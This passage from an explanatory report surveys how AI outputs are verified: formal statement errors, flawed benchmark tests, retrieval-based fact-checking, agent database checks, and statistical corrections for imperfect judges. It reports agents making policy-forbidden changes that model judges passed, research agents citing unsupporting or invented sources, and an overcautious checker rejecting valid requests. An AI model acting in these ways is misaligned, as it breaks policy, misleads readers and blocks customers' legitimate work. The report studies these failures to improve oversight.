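Lean's conventions cause further mistakes. It defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, and it defines division by zero as 0. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean.

Several teams have counted errors in collections of formal statements:

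| Collection | Statements | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, program specifications | 161 | 80 arguably wrong |
| AnnalsChallenge, recent research theorems | 50 | 11 mistranslated before release |
| FormalConjectures, mostly open problems | 3,604 | 511 corrections so far |
| miniF2F, competition problems | 488 | 16 impossible to prove |

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) gives the CLEVER figure. AI agents worked through the benchmark, and CLEVER's creators then reviewed and accepted every finding. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports the next two figures. A team of experts wrote the 50 theorem statements by hand and reviewed each one, but audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found mistakes in 11. The team fixed them before release, and nobody had found another by the time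 of the paper. The last figure is from *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025). The rows can't be compared as error rates because the teams looked for different things and one statement can need several corrections.

If a mistranslation makes the statement false, no valid proof exists, so the checker rejects every attempt. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) corrected 20 faulty statements that two provers had failed to prove. One prover then proved three of the corrected statements, and the other proved two. If a mistranslation makes the statement weaker than intended, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The paper also describes how the AI system Aristotle resolved Erdős Problem 124 in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

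An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement. The results for the 50 research theorems suggest that models can help with the rereading, even when experts wrote the statements.

### Human-written tests

Tests that people wrote before a model attempted the task can't contain that model's misunderstanding. These tests can still be wrong for the task, especially if they were written for something else.

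SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real issues in open-source Python projects and grades the fixes with the projects' own tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

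The auditors found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that was not in the description. One description covered a single issue with a mathematical function, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three issues. Another 5.1% had other faults.

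OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of all 500 problems, 362 of which it didn't audit. Choosing problems this way is also better at finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work, because a model seldom fails a test that is too easy to pass.

OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter used the tasks, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers reviewed each task separately and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

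The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Overly strict tests were another common fault. OpenAI points out that the projects' developers wrote the tests to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

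## Can tools and retrieved documents check claims outside code?

Most of what language models write is prose, which a verifier can't check by running it. But the verifier can look for outside evidence, such as an encyclopedia article, a company's accounts, or the contents of a database after an agent has changed it. It then judges whether the evidence supports the claim, rather than relying on memory. This lets it catch mistakes about things it never learned, if it finds the right evidence and reads it correctly.

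### Splitting a text into claims

Here is an invented paragraph about an invented bridge:

> Elena Marsh designed the Corvin Bridge with her sister Ruth. It opened in 1931 and was the country's longest bridge until 1952. She won the Halden Prize for it.

Suppose that the bridge actually opened in 1934 and that Elena won the prize for a different bridge. The other three claims are true. Checking the paragraph takes six steps, and an error can enter at each one:

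| Step | What the verifier should do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text | List five separate claims | It shortens the last claim to "She won the Halden Prize", which is true |
| Make each claim clear on its own | Replace "she" with "Elena Marsh" and "it" with "the Corvin Bridge" | It replaces "she" with "Ruth Marsh" and checks a claim the paragraph didn't make |
| Write a query | Search for "Corvin Bridge opening date" | It searches for "Corvin Bridge 1931", which favors pages with the wrong date |
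| Retrieve evidence | Find a history of the bridge | It finds only a page about another Corvin Bridge |
| Judge support | Compare the claim with the page | The page reads "completed 1931, opened 1934", and the verifier takes 1931 as the opening date |
| Combine the verdicts | Report the two unsupported claims | It accepts the paragraph because three of the five claims have support |

A language model usually carries out most of these steps. If it shares the generator's mistake, the mistake can affect the query as well as the final judgment.

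### FActScore, CRITIC and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used the share of supported claims as a score. For a text y, a list of its claims A and a knowledge source C, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The formula gives every claim equal weight. It also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly fit these assumptions. The formula ignores omissions, so a text can score 100% by including only a few safe facts.

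In one study, ChatGPT judged claims from biographies it had written. It accepted 90% of them from memory and 65% when it first retrieved passages from Wikipedia. Human annotators found support for only 58%. Even if ChatGPT accepted every supported claim, it must also have accepted at least three-quarters of the unsupported ones when working from memory. Retrieval reduced the gap between its acceptance rate and the annotators' figure from 32 percentage points to 7.

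In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the benefit comes from the evidence or from rechecking the answer. A model answered a question, searched Google, criticized its answer using the results and revised it, up to three times. For comparison, the model also followed the same procedure but wrote the evidence itself instead of searching. The table shows the average change in F1 on three sets of questions. F1 measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

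| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | +5.6 | −0.03 |
| ChatGPT | +7.7 | +2.3 |

Most of the gain came from the search. When the researchers applied corrections only to answers they knew were wrong, the gains rose to 10.3 and 12.4 points. Deciding which answers to change therefore remained a weak point, even with search results.

SAFE, introduced by Wei and colleagues in 2024, uses Google Search instead of a single Wikipedia page. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops irrelevant claims, and runs five searches for each of the rest. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAFE and FActScore with human judgments of 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access checked each claim, and their majority verdict counted as correct. FActScore agreed with that verdict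 on 70% of claims and SAFE on 84%.

The researchers' own method, BAFE, agreed on 89%. It checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for any claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. The Google search can find support for true claims, but it can also lead BAFE to accept false ones. Agreement rates combine both effects, so they don't show which method accepts the fewest false claims.

### Three ways to accept a false claim

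A false claim can get past a search-based verifier when the evidence is missing, when the evidence contains the same mistake, or when the evidence is right and the verifier misreads it. The false acceptance rate is the sum of the three contributions:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{false}) = P(\text{missing})\,a_{\text{missing}} + P(\text{wrong})\,a_{\text{wrong}} + P(\text{right})\,a_{\text{right}}$$

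Each a is the share of false claims that the verifier accepts in that situation. Suppose that for 100 false claims, the search finds nothing useful on 20, wrong evidence on 10 and correct evidence on 70. If the verifier accepts 50% of the first group, 100% of the second and 10% of the third, it accepts 10 + 10 + 7 = 27 false claims. If the search found correct evidence for every claim, the verifier would still accept 10.

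### Missing evidence

A source can lack the fact needed to confirm a true claim. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks the director's name as unsupported because it isn't on Flaherty's Wikipedia page, although it is on the film's.

A poor search can also be worse than none. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 63 real-world claims with the same prompt but different evidence. The model was right on 81% with no evidence, 38% with passages from a simple word-matching search, and 87% with the dataset's reference evidence. On 55 climate claims, the figures were 69%, 60% and 71%, so bad passages don't always lower accuracy as much.

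*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found that retrieved papers barely improved language models' verdicts on biomedical claims. The models scored 0.33 with the claim alone, 0.34 with retrieved papers and 0.65 with reference evidence.

Searching more persistently may not solve the problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims. With a single search per claim, accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower on full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, than on small collections of passages chosen to include the reference evidence. Letting the model plan questions, ask follow-ups or choose its own search tools did not recover the loss.

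### Evidence that contains the same mistake

Several pages that agree are strong evidence only if they don't depend on one another. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before the search, and each page confirms a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. If three independent pages confirm the claim, it is 99.9% likely to be true. If two of the pages are copies of the third, it is only 90% likely to be true, the same as with one page.

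Retrieved pages that agree may share a single source, such as a news agency's story, an old reference book or a page written by a language model. If the generator or a closely related model wrote that page, the search can return the generator's own mistake as if it were outside evidence. To detect this, a verifier would have to trace where each page got its information, because the number of pages that agree doesn't show whether they are independent.

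*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a shared wrong source. The researchers altered one figure in the evidence that a model used to answer questions about company filings. Accuracy fell from 50% to zero, but the model's repeated answers agreed with one another slightly more than before (59%, up from 55%). A check against the altered evidence caught 35% of the errors, while a check against the original passage caught 77%. For a reasoning model, the rates were 68% and 90%. The results for the check against the original passage are a best case, because the researchers already had the right passage.

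The same thing happened in a live test of their system. The system answered a question about NVIDIA's revenue with sample figures for AMD. The checking program passed the answer because it only checked that every number matched the system's own notes, not which company the notes described.

An agent's record of its own work can also be a source of shared error. In an example from *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and report the fifth, but it got the ranking wrong. The verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna, checked the answer against the agent's recorded run and scored it 0.9998. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, correctly declined to verify it fully. Recomputing the ranking would have been an independent check.

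### Correct evidence, wrong verdict

For the small collections in Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, a single search retrieved all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted, even though the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but automatic rules for catching inconsistent replies overturned it.

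One of these claims was that Labor Day cannot honor workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honors those contributions. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the sentence refuted the claim, but then gave the verdict "supported". The rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". This was still wrong, but in this case the rules did prevent a false acceptance.

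When ten judges from eight model families received identical passages, they also abstained or gave verdicts that the rules overturned, so changing the model family doesn't remove the problem.

Many errors in checking claims against retrieved documents are false rejections. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark on checking claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, examined 150 errors on claims whose correct labels were known. In 55% of them, the verifier found the right passage but rejected the claim because a small detail, such as an exact count, did not appear there word for word. In another 36%, the search missed the passage.

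A verifier is more likely to accept a false claim when it fills gaps in the evidence from memory. *InteGround* (2025) found that models often treated incomplete evidence as full support for a claim, which made them much worse than random guessing on one dataset. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed the supporting evidence and found that verifiers often kept their original verdicts, which suggests that those verdicts rested partly on what the verifiers had learned in training.

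A shared error can survive retrieval when the retrieved text doesn't settle the claim. In the leap-year example, the verifier might find a page that reads "Leap years occur every four years, with some exceptions." This is correct, but it doesn't establish whether 1900 was a leap year. A verifier that fills the gap from memory would accept the generator's wrong answer and cite the page as support. The citation would make the verdict look independent, even though it rests on a belief the two models share.

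Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 51 of the 63 real-world claims with no evidence and on 55 with reference evidence. Some of the remaining eight errors may be faults in the dataset's labels. Because a verifier can get many claims right from memory, high accuracy with good evidence does not show that it used the evidence. Developers can test whether it did by removing or reversing the key passage and seeing whether the verdict changes.

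### Citations in research reports

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations, which should make their claims easier to check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write such reports and then retrieved the cited pages. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims that cited them.

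When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only checked that the sources looked right would not have noticed the unsupported claims.

These percentages may be somewhat harsh. A language model judged the support, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgments. They also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which the report's writer may not have intended. Support also doesn't establish whether a claim is true, because a source can be wrong and an unsupported claim can be correct.

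*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are invented. It warns that tests of whether citations support claims overstate reliability if they don't check that each address exists.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. They traced where mistakes begin by comparing sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that picked out passages from single documents made mistakes in 4% of its outputs, while the component that summarized all the results of a search made mistakes in 62%.

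About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. Roughly 31% of these were claims that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-5 mini assigned the method's labels, and they matched human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Giving the orchestrator original passages instead of another agent's notes, and telling it not to use uncited material, made about 5% more of the claims verifiable from their citations.

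Showing a model more of each source can also increase the share of its cited claims that the sources support. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study of small models, this share rose from 45% to 58% with retrieved sources and from 37% to 58% with the correct ones. Even with more text from the correct sources, 42% of cited claims lacked support.

### Checking what an agent did

When an agent books a flight or cancels an order, a verifier can inspect the database instead of relying on the agent's account. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, handled 2,160 conversations.

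The benchmark's native scoring compares the final database with the correct one. A model judge reads the conversation and the agent's tool calls, with or without the policy. The third method, a boundary check, uses no model and only compares whether the agent changed the database with whether the task called for a change.

In one conversation, an agent canceled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely and the model judge passed it, but the other two methods caught the mistake. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed 92% of the conversations that native scoring failed. When it judged a conversation again, it gave the same verdict 98% of the time, so more votes from the same judge would have changed little.

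Two people labeled a sample of 120 conversations. The agent made a forbidden change in 11 of them and did everything right in 55.

| Method | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
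| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |

The policy made little difference to the weaker judge and made the stronger one reject most of the correct work. All the judges came from the same developer as the agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another family would do better.

The boundary check's perfect record on forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task hadn't called for one, which is what the check detects. A harder test is the 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. The boundary check caught 24 of these and native scoring caught 40. In most of the conversations the boundary check missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

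Both methods also need information that a live service may not have. Native scoring needs the correct final database for each task, while the boundary check needs only a label for whether a change should happen, which a company could specify for each type of request. Neither method checks whether the agent followed the policy along the way. Im cites another study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of database changes broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

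Im also tested a model that checked each change before the agent made it, but this did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one retail conversation, the checker rejected a valid request five times because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The software had passed on only the first 800 characters of the database record, and the status came at character 950.

### Claims with no usable record

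Records cannot settle every claim. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a format for recording the basis of each claim an agent makes, such as a measurement, a citation or an inference. A program can then compare a reported lab value with the patient's record, or a quotation with its source. But Kadaboina points out that such records cannot determine whether a diagnosis is correct, a loan applicant is creditworthy or an insurance decision is fair.

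The same is true of forecasts until the event happens, and of unrecorded private conversations. The only document about a new scientific result may be the paper that claims it. A verifier can confirm that the paper makes the claim, but this is not evidence that repeating the experiment would give the same result.

Even a complete record may leave room for interpretation. On two groups of claims in *Peerify* that involved scattered evidence or interpretation, the best verifier was right only 44% and 54% of the time, and giving verifiers the whole paper didn't help. In Im's study, assuming that the agent had always followed the policy matched the human labels 69% of the time. Native scoring, the boundary check and GPT-4.1 mini did no better. The two people who read the same policy agreed on only 65% of conversations at first.

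Im suggests turning each clause of a policy into a condition that a program can check against recorded events, and separately marking the clauses that are open to interpretation. For example, a program could check whether a customer had logged in before a refund, but a person would still have to decide whether the customer's reason was good enough.

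## How far can a small set of trusted labels correct a verifier?

When no program or document can settle whether an output is correct, a developer can have experts carefully label a few hundred outputs, then compare these trusted labels with the verifier's verdicts. The comparison shows how often the verifier accepts wrong outputs and how often it rejects correct ones. These error rates are enough to correct an overall estimate, such as the share of outputs that are correct, but usually not enough to identify which outputs the verifier got wrong.

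### Correcting the acceptance rate

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of a generator's outputs, and a trusted set shows that it accepts 95% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Let s be the unknown share of outputs that are correct, p the share that the verifier accepts, and a and b the shares of correct and wrong outputs that it accepts. Every accepted output is either correct or wrong, so

$$p = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

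Solving for s gives

$$s = \frac{p-b}{a-b} = \frac{0.80-0.30}{0.95-0.30} \approx 0.77$$

The correction lowers the estimated share of correct outputs from 80% to about 77%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that judge outputs.

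The raw acceptance rate can also be too low. If this generator were right 95% of the time, the verifier would accept only 92% of its outputs, because false rejections would outnumber false acceptances. The two kinds of error cancel when about 86% of outputs are correct. The raw rate also understates the differences between generators, because this verifier's acceptance rate rises by only 6.5 points when the share of correct outputs rises by 10 points.

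The trusted set gives only estimates of a and b, and with few labels they are rough. Of 50 outputs chosen at random, only about 12 would be wrong. If the verifier accepted 3 of those 12, the corrected figure would be 79%, and if it accepted 5, the figure would be 72%. Lee and colleagues approximate the variance of the corrected figure as

$$\text{Var}(\hat s) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N} + s^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n_1} + (1-s)^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{n_0}}{(a-b)^2}$$

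where N is the number of verdicts, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs in the trusted set. Running the verifier on more outputs shrinks only the first term. The denominator depends on a − b, which statisticians call Youden's J. For a verifier that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 85% of wrong ones, J is 0.10, and the correction multiplies every sampling error by ten.

In simulations with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that their 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never did. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the trusted labels. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points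 wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the correction directly. They designed the method for scientists who have many cheap predictions and few measurements, but it works the same way for verdicts. Let V be 1 if the verifier accepts an output and 0 if it rejects it, and let Y be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With N unlabeled outputs and n labeled ones, the estimate is

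$$\hat s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - V_j)$$

The first average is the raw acceptance rate, 80% in the example. Suppose that 154 of 200 labeled outputs are correct and 46 are wrong, and that the verifier rejected 8 of the correct ones and accepted 14 of the wrong ones. The average correction is (8 − 14)/200, or −3 points, so the estimate is again 77%. A lenient verifier raises the first average and lowers the second by the same amount, so the estimate is right on average even if the verifier is poor. Its variance is

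$$\text{Var}(\hat s) = \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y-V)}{n}$$

With many verdicts, the first term is close to zero. The second term is small if the verifier is rarely wrong, because Y − V is then almost always zero.

The table compares the methods in this example, with 10,000 verdicts and labeled outputs chosen at random. Each entry is the approximate margin of error at 95% confidence, in percentage points.

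| Labels | Labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.7 | ±12.5 | ±9.1 |
| 100 | ±8.3 | ±8.9 | ±6.5 |
| 200 | ±5.8 | ±6.3 | ±4.6 |
| 400 | ±4.1 | ±4.6 | ±3.3 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is slightly worse than ignoring the verifier and reporting the share of labeled outputs that are correct, because it uses the labels only to measure the verifier's accuracy and discards their information about the generator's. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the correction to beat the labels alone. A verifier that is equally good at recognizing correct and wrong outputs meets it only if it is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

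Both methods need labels that played no part in building the verifier. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses this condition for predictions in general. If a developer rewrites the verifier's instructions until it judges all 200 labeled outputs correctly, the average correction is zero and the estimate equals the raw acceptance rate, even if the verifier is no better on other outputs.

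### How many labels can a verifier save?

In the table, prediction-powered inference with 200 labels is about as precise as 325 labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how large this gain can get. Let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. If the developer chooses outputs at random and uses only accept-or-reject verdicts, no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than

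$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a verifier, however many verdicts it adds. In the example ρ² is 0.47, so 200 labels can be worth at most about 375. A refined version of prediction-powered inference, PPI++, reaches this limit by giving the verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

Their main theorem is that if a verifier is no more accurate than the generator, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the verifier can at best halve the number of labels needed. Suppose a generator gets 90 of 100 outputs right and the verifier misjudges 10. If all 10 errors are false acceptances, the verifier has accepted everything, and its verdicts are useless despite being 90% accurate. If all 10 are false rejections, it accepts 80 outputs, all correct, and rejects 20, half of them correct. Each label is then worth 1.8 times as much as it would be without the verifier.

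The result applies most directly to new models, which may well be better than any available judge. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of expert-judged conversations, the gain from accept-or-reject verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MMLU, the gain was often far lower. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4, but the theorem holds for any verifier that is no more accurate than the generator, including a poorly instructed crowd of people. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

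Shared errors reduce the saving in labels because they lead the verifier to accept more wrong outputs. If the verifier in the example accepted 60% of wrong outputs instead of 30%, the maximum saving, ρ², would fall from 47% to 19%.

### An average does not identify the mistakes

The verifier accepted 8,000 of 10,000 outputs, and the correction implies that about 690 of those are wrong, but not which ones. The 200 labels identify 14 of them. The verifier accepted the rest along with about 7,300 correct outputs, so its verdicts can't be used to tell them apart.

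*Beyond Consensus*, a study led by the National University of Singapore, shows how much the two tasks differ. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. The researchers wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid.

| Method | Largest error in the estimated share |
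|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Rejection by any four judges, after the same repairs | 2.8 points |
| Regression with labels for five generators | 1.2 points |

The regression applies the same equation as the Rogan–Gladen correction to each pair of generator and judge. This gives 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns: one share of valid feedback for each generator and two acceptance rates for each judge. The labels fix some of the unknowns, and the program finds the best-fitting values for the rest. The researchers also used labels to choose the threshold for the rule of rejecting on four objections. According to the project's web page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the regression beat every panel even with labels for only one generator.

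The trusted sets were fairly large, with between 870 and 1,230 feedback items per generator, and the researchers estimated the annotation work at about 200 hours. Accurate estimates were also easier to reach than the table suggests, because five of the six labeled generators had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Guessing 93% for every generator would have been off by at most 2.4 points for those five, though by 6.5 for the sixth. Even an excellent estimate of the total did not change the individual verdicts, and the best voting rule still caught less than a third of the invalid feedback.

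Labels can somewhat improve individual verdicts. For example, Li used half of each benchmark, between 175 and about 1,490 labeled pairs, to derive probabilities from a panel's votes, which can help a developer decide what to check by hand. Without further information about the items, two items with the same votes get the same probability, so the labels do not expose an error that the whole panel makes.

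*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels for only about 10% of the data. The method first uses many model ratings to describe each prompt by the skills it demands and each generator by how strong it is in those skills. It then uses the human labels to learn how much weight people give to each skill, and so predicts human ratings for single prompts. In its basic form, the method can only reweight skills that affected the model ratings, so it can't account for something people care about if none of the model raters picked it up. An optional last step adjusts the descriptions to fit the human labels, but it works best when a prompt has several human labels, and it invalidates the method's confidence intervals.

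### Labels from older outputs or another generator

These calculations assume that the labeled outputs resemble the ones the developer now wants to judge. Tests of the methods often guarantee this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), for example, takes collections with complete human labels and reveals a random 5% to 40% of the labels. A company's trusted set is more likely to come from an older generator and older questions.

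Suppose the labeled outputs came from an older generator that was right half the time. A verifier with the same two acceptance rates would have accepted 62.5% of those outputs, so the average correction would be −12.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would then subtract 12.5 points from the current acceptance rate of 80% and estimate that 67.5% of outputs are correct, which is almost 10 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 77% because it takes only a and b from the labeled outputs, and those have not changed. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen correction was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased when the share of correct outputs shifted.

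But a and b may change too, and shared errors are one reason. For example, the new generator might also be right 77% of the time but be more closely related to the verifier, which now accepts 60% of its wrong outputs. The acceptance rate would then rise to 87%. With the old value of b, the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate the generator's accuracy at 88%, so the verifier's extra errors would appear as an improvement in the generator.

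Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of labels for both models, increased that deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The error grew because the judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen (J = 0.38) than for Gemma (J = 0.09).

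A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also did worse on answers from its relative Gemma 3 (0.18) than on Qwen's (0.53). Mistral Large, an unrelated model, also did worse on Gemma 3's answers, so the gap may exist because Gemma 3's biology answers were harder to judge, rather than because of a family effect.

Using separate labels for each model helped only partly. For Mistral Large, the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. On mathematics questions the judges were more reliable, and the difference in J between the two models was not statistically significant. Correcting with shared labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the two models were practically equal.

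Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for every generator before reusing any labels, which reduces the number of labels that reuse saves. The measurement also takes many labels. With 50 wrong outputs from each of two generators, a rise in false acceptance from 30% to 45% would not be statistically significant. Finding 50 wrong outputs takes about 217 labels when 77% of outputs are correct.

### Labels that contain the verifier's mistakes

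Labels that repeat the verifier's errors are a worse problem than an outdated trusted set, which can at least be accurate about the outputs it describes. Suppose the people who label the 200 outputs see the verifier's verdicts first and mark all 14 false acceptances as correct. The trusted set then counts 168 outputs as correct instead of 154, and the verifier appears never to accept a wrong output. The average correction becomes +4 points, so prediction-powered inference gives 84%, as does the Rogan–Gladen correction. This estimate is further from the true 77% than the raw acceptance rate of 80%.

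If annotators agreed with half of the verifier's false acceptances, the correction would cancel out, leaving an estimate of about 80.5%. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around this wrong figure. Hiding the verdicts from annotators removes one source of this error, but an annotator who consults a related model about a difficult item could reintroduce it.

Some trusted sets contain labels written by a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39. The agents and judges in the study all came from one model family. The paper lists both facts among its limitations. For those 39 samples, a high agreement rate means that a judge agreed with another model, possibly one from the same family.

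Models may also write the items themselves. To test a verifier, researchers often ask a model for a deliberately wrong answer and label it "wrong" without checking what the model produced. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes how this went wrong in a comparison of Turkish and English. A judge, GLM, had to choose between a factual answer and an invented one, and it chose correctly 96% of the time in English and about 64% in Turkish.

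In a comparison of Turkish items written by two models, GLM seemed to have particular trouble with one model's items. The difference remained when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500, and Ballı worked out a detailed explanation for it. But the cause was a setting that limited that model to five tokens when it wrote the Turkish answers, so many of its "wrong" answers were fragments of a few words. The difference disappeared when the setting was corrected. Ballı found the fault by reading the answers, after the statistical checks had missed it because they all examined the judges' verdicts and not the items.

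The fault was a programming mistake rather than an error that two models shared, but a model that misunderstands a subject could spoil a trusted set in the same way, for example by writing a "wrong" answer that is actually right. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything. Another safeguard is to make wrong answers mechanically, which Ballı did by changing a number in correct sentences. Ballı deliberately left 20 of the 50 sentences unaltered, and a simple text comparison found all 20.

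### Can a calculation detect contaminated labels?

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure how far a trusted set, which the paper calls an anchor, shares the judges' errors. In the paper's model, each judge's score for an item is the sum of the item's true quality, an error that all the judges share, and the judge's own noise. An anchor's score is the sum of the true quality, some amount of the shared error, and noise. A clean anchor contains none of the shared error.

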